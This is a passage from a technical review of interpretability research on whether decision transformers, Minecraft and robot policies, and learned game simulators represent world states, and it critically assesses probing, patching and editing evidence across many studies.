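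In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese studied a network small enough to examine piece by piece. The environment is a walled grid with a goal in one corner and obstacles that move at random. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and it sees only a 7 × 7 area. Walking into a wall or an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, with less for slower routes, and running out of time earns 0.

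The recordings came from a reinforcement-learning agent during its own training, so they included both failures and successes. Bloom and Colognese trained decision transformers of several sizes and analysed the one that most consistently performed well. It had one layer, two attention heads and a context of one time step, so its only inputs were the return-to-go and the current view. They also removed the normalisation steps, which let them split the score for each action into a sum of contributions from the network's parts.

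The network behaved differently at three values of the return-to-go:

| Behaviour | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

At these values, the agent's average return was close to the one requested, but at low positive values it was not. With a return-to-go of 0.3, for example, the agent tended to earn closer to 0.8, probably because the recordings contained many more returns near 0.8.

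Bloom and Colognese then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average:

| Component removed | Return-to-go | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | The agent enters the goal from above |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | The agent walks into obstacles |
| Feed-forward part | −1 | The agent heads into the goal from the left |

The network relied on different components to avoid the same goal, depending on the direction of approach. A general rule against stepping onto the goal would work the same way from both directions. The goal was always in the same corner, so an agent coming from above had a wall on its left, and one coming from the left had a wall on its right. The network may have learned two separate patterns that include the walls.

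Wall avoidance depended on an unintended effect of the input format. The software describes each square with one code number for its object and another for its colour. Bloom and Colognese fed these numbers directly into the network instead of giving each kind of object its own input. An obstacle is coded as 6 and the goal as 8, so the object input for an obstacle was three quarters as large as the one for the goal.

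For the square directly in front of the agent, training produced a weight of 0.27 on the object number and −0.742 on the colour number. Their weighted sum shows how strongly that square pushes the network towards stepping forward rather than turning right:

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Push towards stepping forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
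| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The network detects a wall here mainly by its high colour number. It avoids walls even when walking into one would earn the requested return of −1, because the view makes it avoid walls before attention has any effect, and the return-to-go can affect the action only through attention.

The same sum barely distinguishes an obstacle from an empty square, so the network needs head 1 to avoid obstacles. When something is in front of the agent, this head attends to the view instead of the return-to-go, and high object numbers then reduce the score for stepping forward. The goal also has a high object number, and an early version of the network avoided it along with the obstacles until Bloom and Colognese trained it more often on the final steps of the recordings. Bloom later reported mostly similar results with a better encoding.

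Bloom and Colognese describe what the network learned as "trigrams", which combine a return-to-go and some feature of the view to give an action. For example, a return-to-go of 0.9 and an obstacle ahead lead to a turn. These look like heuristics, because each rule covers one local situation and none requires the network to represent the next state. They do contain some information about consequences. With a return-to-go of −1 and an obstacle ahead, the network steps forward because that ended in −1 in the recordings.

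But this network had little opportunity to learn anything other than trigrams. It could not remember earlier views, the obstacles moved at random, and the goal never moved. A table that gave the right action probabilities for each combination of return-to-go and view would achieve the lowest possible loss. Finding trigrams here is therefore weak evidence that larger decision transformers rely on them. Bloom and Colognese also chose training settings that favoured an interpretable network, and they present the analysis as a proof of concept.

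### Remembering an object

A network with a longer context can face a task that requires memory. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023), Bloom trained a three-layer decision transformer, MemoryDT, on such a task. The agent starts beside a key or a ball and walks down a corridor. At the end there is a key on one side and a ball on the other, and the agent gets a reward for going to the object that matches the first one:

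| First object | Object on the left | Object on the right | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | Left |
| Key | Ball | Key | Right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | Right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | Left |

The turn depends on both the first object and the arrangement at the end of the corridor. When the agent reaches the end, it can no longer see the first object, so the network has to identify that object from an earlier observation. The network's context covers nine time steps, which is long enough to include that observation.

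The training data were 24,000 episodes from a recurrent agent that had already learned the task. In two thirds of them, Bloom made the agent's choices much more random so that the data would include failures. With a return-to-go of about 0.9, MemoryDT usually walked to the end and turned towards the matching object, but with a return-to-go of 0 it turned towards the other one.

In one of the four arrangements, with a high return-to-go, MemoryDT split its probability between actions. When it took the most probable action at each step, it turned round until the first object was visible again, then went to the correct target. With a return-to-go of 0 in the same arrangement, it chose the wrong target 88% of the time. Bloom took this as a sign that MemoryDT had the information it needed even without looking back. If the recorded agent also looked back in this situation, MemoryDT may simply be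 imitating it.

Bloom used activation patching to trace the information about the first object. Attention moved this information from the only observation that showed the object directly to the observation where the network chose which way to turn.

In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), Bloom and Jay Bailey then investigated how the network stores this fact. Each observation is a list of items such as "key at (2,6)", with positions measured relative to the agent. Every item has its own learned vector of 256 numbers, and the network adds up the vectors of the items present. This format doesn't indicate that a key at (2,6) and a key at (4,2) could be the same key seen from different places.

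Bloom and Bailey selected the learned vectors for keys and balls at places where the first object can appear as the agent moves. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounted for 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls wherever they were. The vectors for a key and a ball at the same place also pointed in roughly opposite directions, as one might expect of two objects that can't occupy the same square.

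The result was less general for the two objects at the end of the corridor. The network had one direction for their arrangement seen from the start and another for the same arrangement seen from the end, with only slight evidence of a direction common to both.

Bloom and Bailey tested the direction for the first object with adversarial inputs. If the first object was a key, they left it in place and added two balls to the first observation, at (0,5) and (4,2). The agent would normally see the first object at those positions only later, so the training data contained no such observation. They scored the effect on the preference between left and right from 0 (no change) to 1 (the same change as replacing the key with a ball). Most scores were between 0.80 and 0.90, and the highest was 0.92.

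A single decoy had less consistent effects, ranging from almost none to about half the effect of the pair. In one case, a decoy at (0,5) had 43% of the pair's effect, while a decoy at (4,2) had 3%. The pair also worked on a second network, which had a different feed-forward design but was trained on the same data.

Bloom and Bailey also edited the first observation's vector directly, changing only its component along the direction they had found. The network's preference between left and right changed in much the same way as it had with the decoys. But with a high return-to-go, flipping this component did not reverse the turn for one of the two arrangements at the end of the corridor, so MemoryDT only partly follows the rule in the table.

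These edits are good evidence that MemoryDT uses a fact the agent can no longer see, but weaker evidence that it had to infer anything. Each observation's vector is a sum over the items in the input, so a linear probe could find the same direction in the raw input. The representation is causal but not learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions. The first object also never changes, so the network can look it up when needed. An Othello disc can change owner several times during a game, so the board is a much better test of how a network updates a state.

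The decoys also suggest that MemoryDT identifies the first object with a heuristic, adding up evidence for "key" and "ball" from several places. This works as long as only one such object is present, but two false balls can outweigh a real key.

### Walking blindfolded

A better test of state tracking hides something that changes with every action. *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng et al., 2023) does this in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions such as "go to the grey key". Its networks are trained on recorded trajectories, again with a loss that covers only the actions, but they are not strictly decision transformers because they receive an instruction instead of a return-to-go.

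In the simpler of Yun and colleagues' two worlds, the agent moves around a single 6 × 6 room with eight objects. They generated a million successful trajectories with a scripted program and trained two six-layer transformers on them. One received the state at every step, while the other was "blindfolded" and received only the instruction, the starting board and the actions so far. This was too little information to learn what the instructions meant, so in half of the training examples the blindfolded network also received the state just before the agent completed its task. During testing, the only state it received was the starting board.

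They then trained two-layer probes to read the current state from the activations at the latest action. The location scores below are percentages of correct answers. The others are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, which gives rare kinds of object as much weight as common ones. "Nearby" means the 3 × 3 area around the agent:

| What the prediction comes from | Agent's location | Objects on the board | Colours on the board | Nearby objects | Nearby colours |
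|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the starting board | 7.4 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 39.8 | 23.2 |
| Blindfolded network, untrained | 10.2 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Blindfolded network, trained | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Network that sees every state, trained | 97.8 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

The location result is the most impressive because actions such as "turn left" and "move forward" don't give a position. The network has to work it out from the starting square, the agent's heading and every forward step. The same kind of probe almost completely failed on an untrained network, and it reached only 26.6% when it read the encoded starting board before the transformer layers. The trained layers must therefore compute most of the location information.

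The board results look worse. Copying the starting board would score far higher than the probe, since little except the agent moves in this world. But some of this gap may come from the probe or from the way the network compresses each board into a single vector. When Yun and colleagues probed the current board's encoding in the network that saw every state, they got only 73.0 for objects and 78.7 for colours, which is not so far above the blindfolded network's scores.

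In a harder world with four rooms, locked doors and instructions with several steps, the probe still identified the blindfolded agent's location 99.0% of the time. It did worse on nearby colours, scoring 47.1, compared with 71.9 for the network that was given every state.

Instructions affected what the networks represented. When Yun and colleagues trained the blindfolded network in the single room without instructions, the probe's accuracy for the agent's location fell from 99.5% to 88.1%. Its score for colours on the board fell from 67.4 to 21.4, barely above its score on the untrained network. An agent told to find a grey key needs to distinguish grey from red, but without an instruction, colour hardly helps to predict the next action.

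The fall in location accuracy is more surprising, because the instruction doesn't change where past moves have taken the agent. One explanation is that the next action is harder to predict when the network isn't given the destination, so training puts less pressure on it to track the agent precisely. Results from the network that received every state support this explanation. Without instructions, its location score fell from 97.8% to 72.2%, even though its input included the location.

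In another experiment, closer to the Othello setup, Yun and colleagues kept the same room layout and trained a network on 10,000 action sequences without boards or instructions. A probe found the agent's location 44.0% of the time, compared with 12.1% for always answering with the starting square. It scored 87.1 on whether nearby squares were occupied, against a baseline of 50.0. The network had learned something about the room from the actions, but its representation was much less accurate than when it was given the starting board.

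The blindfolded network could also complete tasks. Yun and colleagues tested it on 108 new tasks in the single room. Some used combinations of object and colour that had never been targets in training, and others placed targets in a part of the room where such objects had never appeared. It performed competitively with the network that received every state. In the four-room world it succeeded less often than that network, but much more often than an agent acting at random.

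These results make it unlikely that the network had memorised action sequences, but they don't show that it used the represented location to choose its actions. It could have planned a complete route from the starting board and followed it by counting steps. A probe might still find the agent's location, because the location can be worked out from the route and the number of steps taken.

An intervention could help separate these explanations. Suppose the grey key is two squares to the agent's right. If a researcher edited the network's representation to place the key on the left, a network that used this location should turn the other way, while one that only counted steps should continue as before. Yun and colleagues used only probes. They also didn't check how well their two-layer probes could learn arbitrary labels, so the probes may have computed some of the information themselves instead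 of reading it from the network.

### Research since 2023

Very few papers have studied the internals of decision transformers. Most of the newer ones try to improve benchmark scores, and they usually analyze only attention patterns or summary statistics. None of the later studies discussed here edits a represented world state, so MemoryDT remains the best causal evidence for this kind of network. That evidence comes from one small model.

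Several researchers have examined how decision transformers use the return-to-go. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) blames the gap between requested and actual returns on too little attention to the return tokens, and proposes a design that can't ignore them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that most of these tokens are unnecessary. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward that the agent has already received:

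rₜ = R̂ₜ − R̂ₜ₊₁

In the standard formalism, the observations and actions already contain everything useful about the hidden state, so past rewards add nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the return-to-go from the input sequence and used only its latest value to adjust the final activations. In one test with a simulated one-legged robot, this raised the score from 68.3 to 99.4.

Wang and colleagues also compared attention patterns. In theory, the current state is enough to choose an action in these simulations, but the ordinary decision transformer spread its attention over many earlier steps, while the new design attended more to recent ones. They infer that redundant returns had interfered with attention, but their control makes this doubtful. When they kept the original design and only blocked attention to the older returns, the score in the same test rose to just 69.1. The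 new way of supplying the return-to-go probably accounts for most of the improvement. An attention pattern also shows only where information came from, not whether the network used it to represent the world.

Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025), in *Toward Explainable Offline RL*, studied decision transformers with an added training signal based on curiosity. They measured how much the networks' internal vectors varied, how long they were and how similar their directions were, then correlated these measures with scores on four simulated walking tasks. The correlations may help explain which training methods work well, but they can't show whether a vector represents, for example, the angle of a knee. The researchers did not edit the vectors or decode such facts from them.

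The recent agent most similar to MemoryDT has to discover a hidden rule. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer to sort shapes into four buckets. One of two rules applies in each episode. For example, a circle belongs in bucket 0 under one rule and in bucket 1 under the other. The agent isn't told which rule applies and must infer it from whether the game accepts each move. Tan and colleagues trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, without a return-to-go, so it is not a decision transformer.

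The trained agent typically tried a move that fitted one rule and switched to the other if the game rejected it. Its weights were fixed during these tests, so it must have used the feedback in its input. Tan and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from which the agent chose its moves. Some features were active mainly when the agent chose a particular shape or bucket. One was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move succeeded about half the time, as expected before the agent knows the rule.

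These features are weak evidence that the agent represents the rule. The shape and bucket are parts of the move it is about to make, and the autoencoder was trained to favor features that helped predict the agent's move scores. Another feature was active when the agent correctly put a square in bucket 2, which is right under only one of the rules. But a feature for the rule should also be active when the agent applies the same rule to a circle or a star, and Tan and colleagues don't report such a feature.

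## Generalist agents, robot policies and learned simulators

Agents that play Minecraft or move a robot arm have far larger networks than MemoryDT, and they receive images rather than a list of the objects in a small grid. Researchers can still probe and edit these networks, but they often have no complete world state to check the results against. Many published claims about world models in such agents therefore rest on weaker tests than those used for the Othello and taxi models.

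### Gato and transfer between tasks

Gato's published results are mostly about performance, including how quickly it learns new tasks. Reed and colleagues held back four tasks, then fine-tuned a 364-million-parameter version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared versions that had first learned from all the data, from the same family of tasks only, from images and text only, or from nothing:

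| New task | Which earlier training helped |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | All the data helped most, then the same family; images and text didn't help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | The same order, with smaller differences; images and text alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | The same family was enough; images and text also helped |
| Boxing on the Atari | Nothing; the untrained network seemed to learn best |

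This only partly supports the sixth premise, that a network uses the same state and rules when it learns something new. Gato had been trained on dozens of other Atari games, so any general knowledge of how things move in those games should have helped with Boxing. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

In all of Gato's training data for a real robot arm, the arm stacked a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, with some simulated ones mixed in, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. But that network also had to learn to recognise blocks and control the arm, so the gap doesn't show that Gato had learned what happens to a block when the arm lets go.

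Reed and colleagues also briefly examined Gato's internals. Its attention followed the relevant objects in Breakout and block stacking, and its average activations halfway through the network formed a separate cluster for each task. The clusters show that Gato distinguishes tasks, which is easy when their inputs look so different, but not whether it represents things like a block's position.

In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) released an open agent of the same kind as Gato, along with its training data. Apparently no published study has probed or edited the world state in either network, so nobody knows whether Gato has a world model.

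### A villager mistaken for a tree

VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters, first learned to imitate 70,000 hours of human play and then learned to make a diamond pickaxe through reinforcement learning. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) examines how the agent performs a task that takes three to ten minutes when its transformer can attend to only the last 6.4 seconds.

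Jucys and colleagues found that VPT attends mainly to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, such as the frame in which a message about a new stone pickaxe appears. The older frames might help the network identify which stage of the task it has reached, although the researchers call this speculative. Memory matters, because when they reset it at every step, VPT struggled to chop a single log and never crafted anything. But some attention patterns have little to do with the game. One head attended to every fourth frame even when they showed VPT the same image 1,000 times.

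In their best-known experiment, the researchers stood a villager, a computer-controlled character in brown clothes, under some tree leaves and logs, with invisible blocks around it so that it couldn't walk away. Players chop wood by punching it, and in about 30% of episodes VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 blows.

This is a clear case of a surface cue steering an action. Something brown and upright beneath green leaves is nearly always a tree trunk, so the cue works well unless someone arranges an exception. It is less clear what went wrong inside VPT. The network might map "brown under green" directly to "attack". It might also represent a trunk where the villager stands and then act sensibly on that mistake, much as the taxi model makes turns that would be legal at the intersection where it wrongly places itself. Both explanations predict what happened in one recorded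 episode, where VPT punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above, as it would with a real tree.

VPT did seem to treat the villager a little differently from a trunk. In front of a real tree, it often attacked with a probability above 99.99%. When Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack with a probability below 99%, VPT left the villager alone and still chopped trees, although it later got stuck trying to dig.

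Jucys and colleagues also switched off individual attention-head outputs, 8,192 in all, at each frame of an episode. This changed the probability of an attack only when VPT was already uncertain. None of these tests located a representation of a tree or a villager. They studied only one trained copy of VPT, and compare themselves to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat.

### Robot policies and the future image

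Most recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Their designers usually start with a network already trained on huge collections of images and text, then train it on robot recordings. Such a policy may therefore have learned from captions, rather than from state transitions, that mugs stand on tables.

OpenVLA is a policy of this kind with seven billion parameters. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether its activations contain information about what will happen next. Reading the present scene would prove little, because the camera image already shows it. They therefore defined a transition as a difference between two of the network's own image encodings:

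Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

Here eₜ is the average of the image's patch vectors at step t, and K is the number of steps ahead. The probe had to predict Δe from the activations at step t in one of four later layers. Subtracting eₜ makes the test harder because successive images are almost identical.

These are the R² values of the best probes on 400 episodes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks:

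| Group of tasks | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

In every case, these probes beat the best probe that received only eₜ. The advantage was less consistent in an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, and sometimes reversed. It was smaller in copies fine-tuned on LIBERO than in OpenVLA itself. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, which emerges with broad training.

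That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Each recorded state comes with one action and one future, and OpenVLA is trained to output the action. Its activations should therefore contain plenty of information about where the arm is about to go, and a probe could use that to predict much of the change in the image. Like the network trained only on squares in the six-square world, OpenVLA could forecast what usually happens next without representing what a different action would do.

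The baseline is also rather weak. Averaging the image patches discards much of the information about where things are. The later layers can mix information between patches before the averaging, so their activations may simply give the probe a better description of the present scene. 12 of the 16 best probes also received eₜ as well as the activations, so they had more input than the baseline.

The comparison with the early checkpoint shows that the probes don't get the same result from every network. But a less trained policy is probably worse at choosing actions, which would make the arm's next movement harder to decode from its activations. Molinari and colleagues made no interventions, because their averaging made it impossible to isolate and edit part of a predicted transition. The study shows that OpenVLA's activations help predict the near future under ordinary behaviour, which is well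 short of showing that it has learned a causal world model.

### Trying other actions

A better test varies the action while keeping the state fixed. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time. The simulated task was to put two mugs on two plates. At 404 points in the task, the researchers tried 32 different action sequences and recorded where the mugs ended up.

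Their probe multiplied features of the activations by features of the action sequence, so the same actions could have different effects in different scenes. On new episodes, it predicted how far the mugs moved with an R² of 0.90 to 0.98. A simpler probe, in which a sequence of actions has the same effect in every scene, scored 0.80 to 0.95. The difference suggests that OpenVLA-OFT's activations contain enough information about the scene to predict how an action's effect depends on it.

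Jeong and colleagues say that the representation encodes how an action will affect the objects. But they gave the probe the actions and trained it on almost 13,000 outcomes, so the probe itself may have learned to predict the effects.

They also edited the activations just before the part of the network that outputs actions, which they call the action head. The table shows the typical difference in a mug's final height, in millimetres, between pushing the activations one way and pushing them equally far the other way:

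| Direction of the edit | White mug | Yellow-and-white mug |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the action's effect, combined with the action head | +12.9 | +11.2 |
| Probe for the action's effect alone | +2.1 | +5.5 |
| Probe for the mug's current height | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Random | −0.6 | −1.0 |

The successful method calculates how a small edit would change the actions, then uses the probe to predict how those actions would change the mug's height. It worked about as well as a method that had access to the simulator. Jeong and colleagues rightly distinguish decoding a quantity from controlling it.

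Neither result shows whether OpenVLA-OFT uses a model of consequences. In the successful edit, the prediction of what the actions will do comes from the researchers' probe. The edit to the mug's current height failed, but that doesn't mean the policy ignores the mug's position. If the network represented the mug as higher than it was, the policy might reasonably lift it less.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that steering with a fixed edit also reduces task success, and that adjusting the edit continually during the task reduces it less.

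### Reading a robot's progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for something simpler in another robot policy, π0.5. If a successful run takes T steps, the share still remaining at step t is

τ = 1 − t/T

A linear probe could read this from π0.5 with an R² of 0.95. Probing also worked on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on, before any robot training. It worked much better after large-scale robot training, so the recordings were one source of this information but not the only one.

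The researchers then changed the instruction from, for example, "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", while the robot continued with the pear. The probe's output barely changed, although the robot was no longer making progress on the instructed task. The probe was probably estimating the arm's progress from the images alone. A probe trained to respond to changed instructions did so, but its R² on ordinary runs fell to 0.33.

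Steering also failed. When Bhardwaj and colleagues edited an early layer to show 20% more progress, probes in the later layers still gave the same progress as before, and the robot's actions didn't start to resemble those from later in the task. So π0.5 doesn't seem to use progress, even though a probe can infer it from the activations. The test isn't decisive, because the unedited images still showed how far the arm had got, and the edit was to only one layer, when even Othello-GPT needed edits at several.

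A signal can be useful to people even if the network doesn't use it. In *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a similar probe raised an alarm when a robot fell behind its expected progress. Given one failed and one successful run, the probe ranked the failed one as more suspicious about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on real robots.

Some newer policies learn to predict future observations as well as actions, which ought to favour learning a world model. But *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) found that when policies predict the future only during training, the part that chooses actions makes little use of the predictive information. The paper adds layers to pass this information to that part.

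### Simulators of Breakout and Pong

A learned simulator receives an action and predicts the next observation, so it must predict transitions to do well. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) compared two simulators of Atari games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and uses a ten-layer transformer to predict the next frame's tokens. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates a frame by starting with noise and gradually removing it.

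These are the R² values of linear probes for Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks:

| What the probe reads | Ball, across | Ball, up and down | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

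A negative R² means the probe does worse than always predicting the average. The random network's scores are suspiciously low, because the paddle's position can be recovered almost perfectly from the pixels and a random network would usually preserve some of that information. The baseline probes may have overfitted their training frames, which would make the trained models look better by comparison.

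The ball's position is more interesting than the paddle's, but it is also visible in the input. In IRIS, probes of the image compressor already predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83, and probes of the transformer reached only 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles motion instead, which probes of single frames can't fully assess. The ball's velocity would be a better target, because no single frame shows it and the simulator needs it to predict the next frame.

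Zhang also pushed the activations in IRIS's fifth layer along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that IRIS uses the represented positions, but the test measured only how much the predictions changed, and larger pushes in almost any direction that affects the predictions would change them more. A test of causal use would check whether an edit that moves the represented ball to the left makes the ball appear further left in the next frame.

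### Whether an edit lasts

Even that would test only one step. If we move the represented ball to the left and the next frame shows it there, the edit might have changed only the part of the network that draws the ball. But if the ball then continues from its new position, bounces off the left wall and misses a paddle it would otherwise have hit, the network must be applying its rules to the edited state. A lasting effect is therefore stronger evidence than a change in one frame, because it tests whether the network both uses the state and updates it.

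The later effects also have to be correct. A smudge that stayed on the screen forever wouldn't show that the simulator had learned any physics.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, tested persistence in DIAMOND and two other simulators: DreamerV3, which has a recurrent memory, and STORM, which has a transformer. They let each simulator run on its own predictions for four steps, made one edit, and let it run for eight more. An identical run without the edit used the same actions and the same random noise. If q(h) is the accuracy of the prediction h steps after the edit, then

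immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_unedited(0)

sustained gain = average of q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h) for h = 1 to 8

Their main edit replaced the activations at one place with those the simulator would compute from the real observation. Here are the immediate and sustained gains, in percentage points. Crafter is a survival game, Cartpole involves a pole on a moving cart, and CoinRun is a platform game. Each has its own measure of accuracy, so the columns aren't comparable with one another:

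| Simulator | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 15.2, then 10.8 | 6.0, then 9.0 | 7.6, then 4.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.7, then 1.2 | 0.5, then 0.9 | 1.1, then 1.2 |
| STORM | 8.3, then 3.6 | 12.1, then 8.9 | 6.2, then 3.4 |

The correction improved later predictions in all nine cases, although its effect often faded. In one CoinRun example, it raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the correction and 61.3% without it.

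Cartpole is the most informative of the three because the pole keeps moving, so a simulator can't preserve a correction just by copying it from frame to frame, as it could with terrain, which mostly stays in place. DIAMOND's gain on Cartpole grew over time, reaching 12.7 points at the eighth step. Small errors in a swinging pole may turn into large ones, so an early correction can become more valuable with time.

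The edit also replaced a large block of activations at once, so it was closer to giving the simulator the real scene than to changing one fact, such as the color of a disc on an Othello board. The result shows that the simulators can carry better information forward, but not which variables they track.

Yao and colleagues tried ten methods that estimate a correction without access to the real activations, and these did much worse. Of 90 combinations of method, simulator and task, 25 helped on the validation data but hurt on the test data. The methods had only 15 to 36 training examples per task, which probably explains part of the failure. In one case, DreamerV3 on Cartpole, a learned edit clearly beat the reference correction.

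Edits trained to improve the next four predictions, instead of the current one, sometimes lasted longer. They beat the original method in three of nine cases at the moment of the edit, but in six of nine at steps 17 to 24.

One experiment tested which parts of each simulator's state carry an edit forward by restoring different parts to their unedited values one step later. Restoring the newest generated frame removed most of the edit's later effect in DIAMOND, as did restoring the recurrent memory in DreamerV3. STORM, the only transformer of the three, relied on both its latest compressed frame and its stored history.

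DIAMOND's result shows that an edit can persist without any lasting internal state. The simulator's only memory is the last four frames, so an edit survives mainly because it appears in them. Anything out of view for more than four frames is lost.

### Objects out of view

Simulators can also lose objects that are still in the scene. Yao and colleagues had planned to include Breakout, but a ball detector found the ball in 86% of the frames DIAMOND generated, 5% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. The STORM model they tested came from an interrupted training run, so its score may be weak evidence about STORM's design.

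*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts compressed representations of hidden parts of a scene. When an object disappeared from view, one version at first gave a 0.92 probability that it was still there, then 0.00 about a quarter of a second later. As with the robot policies, the model's predictions failed to use information that a probe could find, since the encoder still represented the object as present.

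Video models, including larger ones, have trouble with events that continue off screen. If a camera turns away from a bath while the tap is running, the bath should be fuller when the camera turns back. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models and found that the models tend to resume an event where the camera left it. Increasing the size of the video model Wan from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters didn't fix this, and its score for the state of things that came back into view fell from 0.66 to 0.62.
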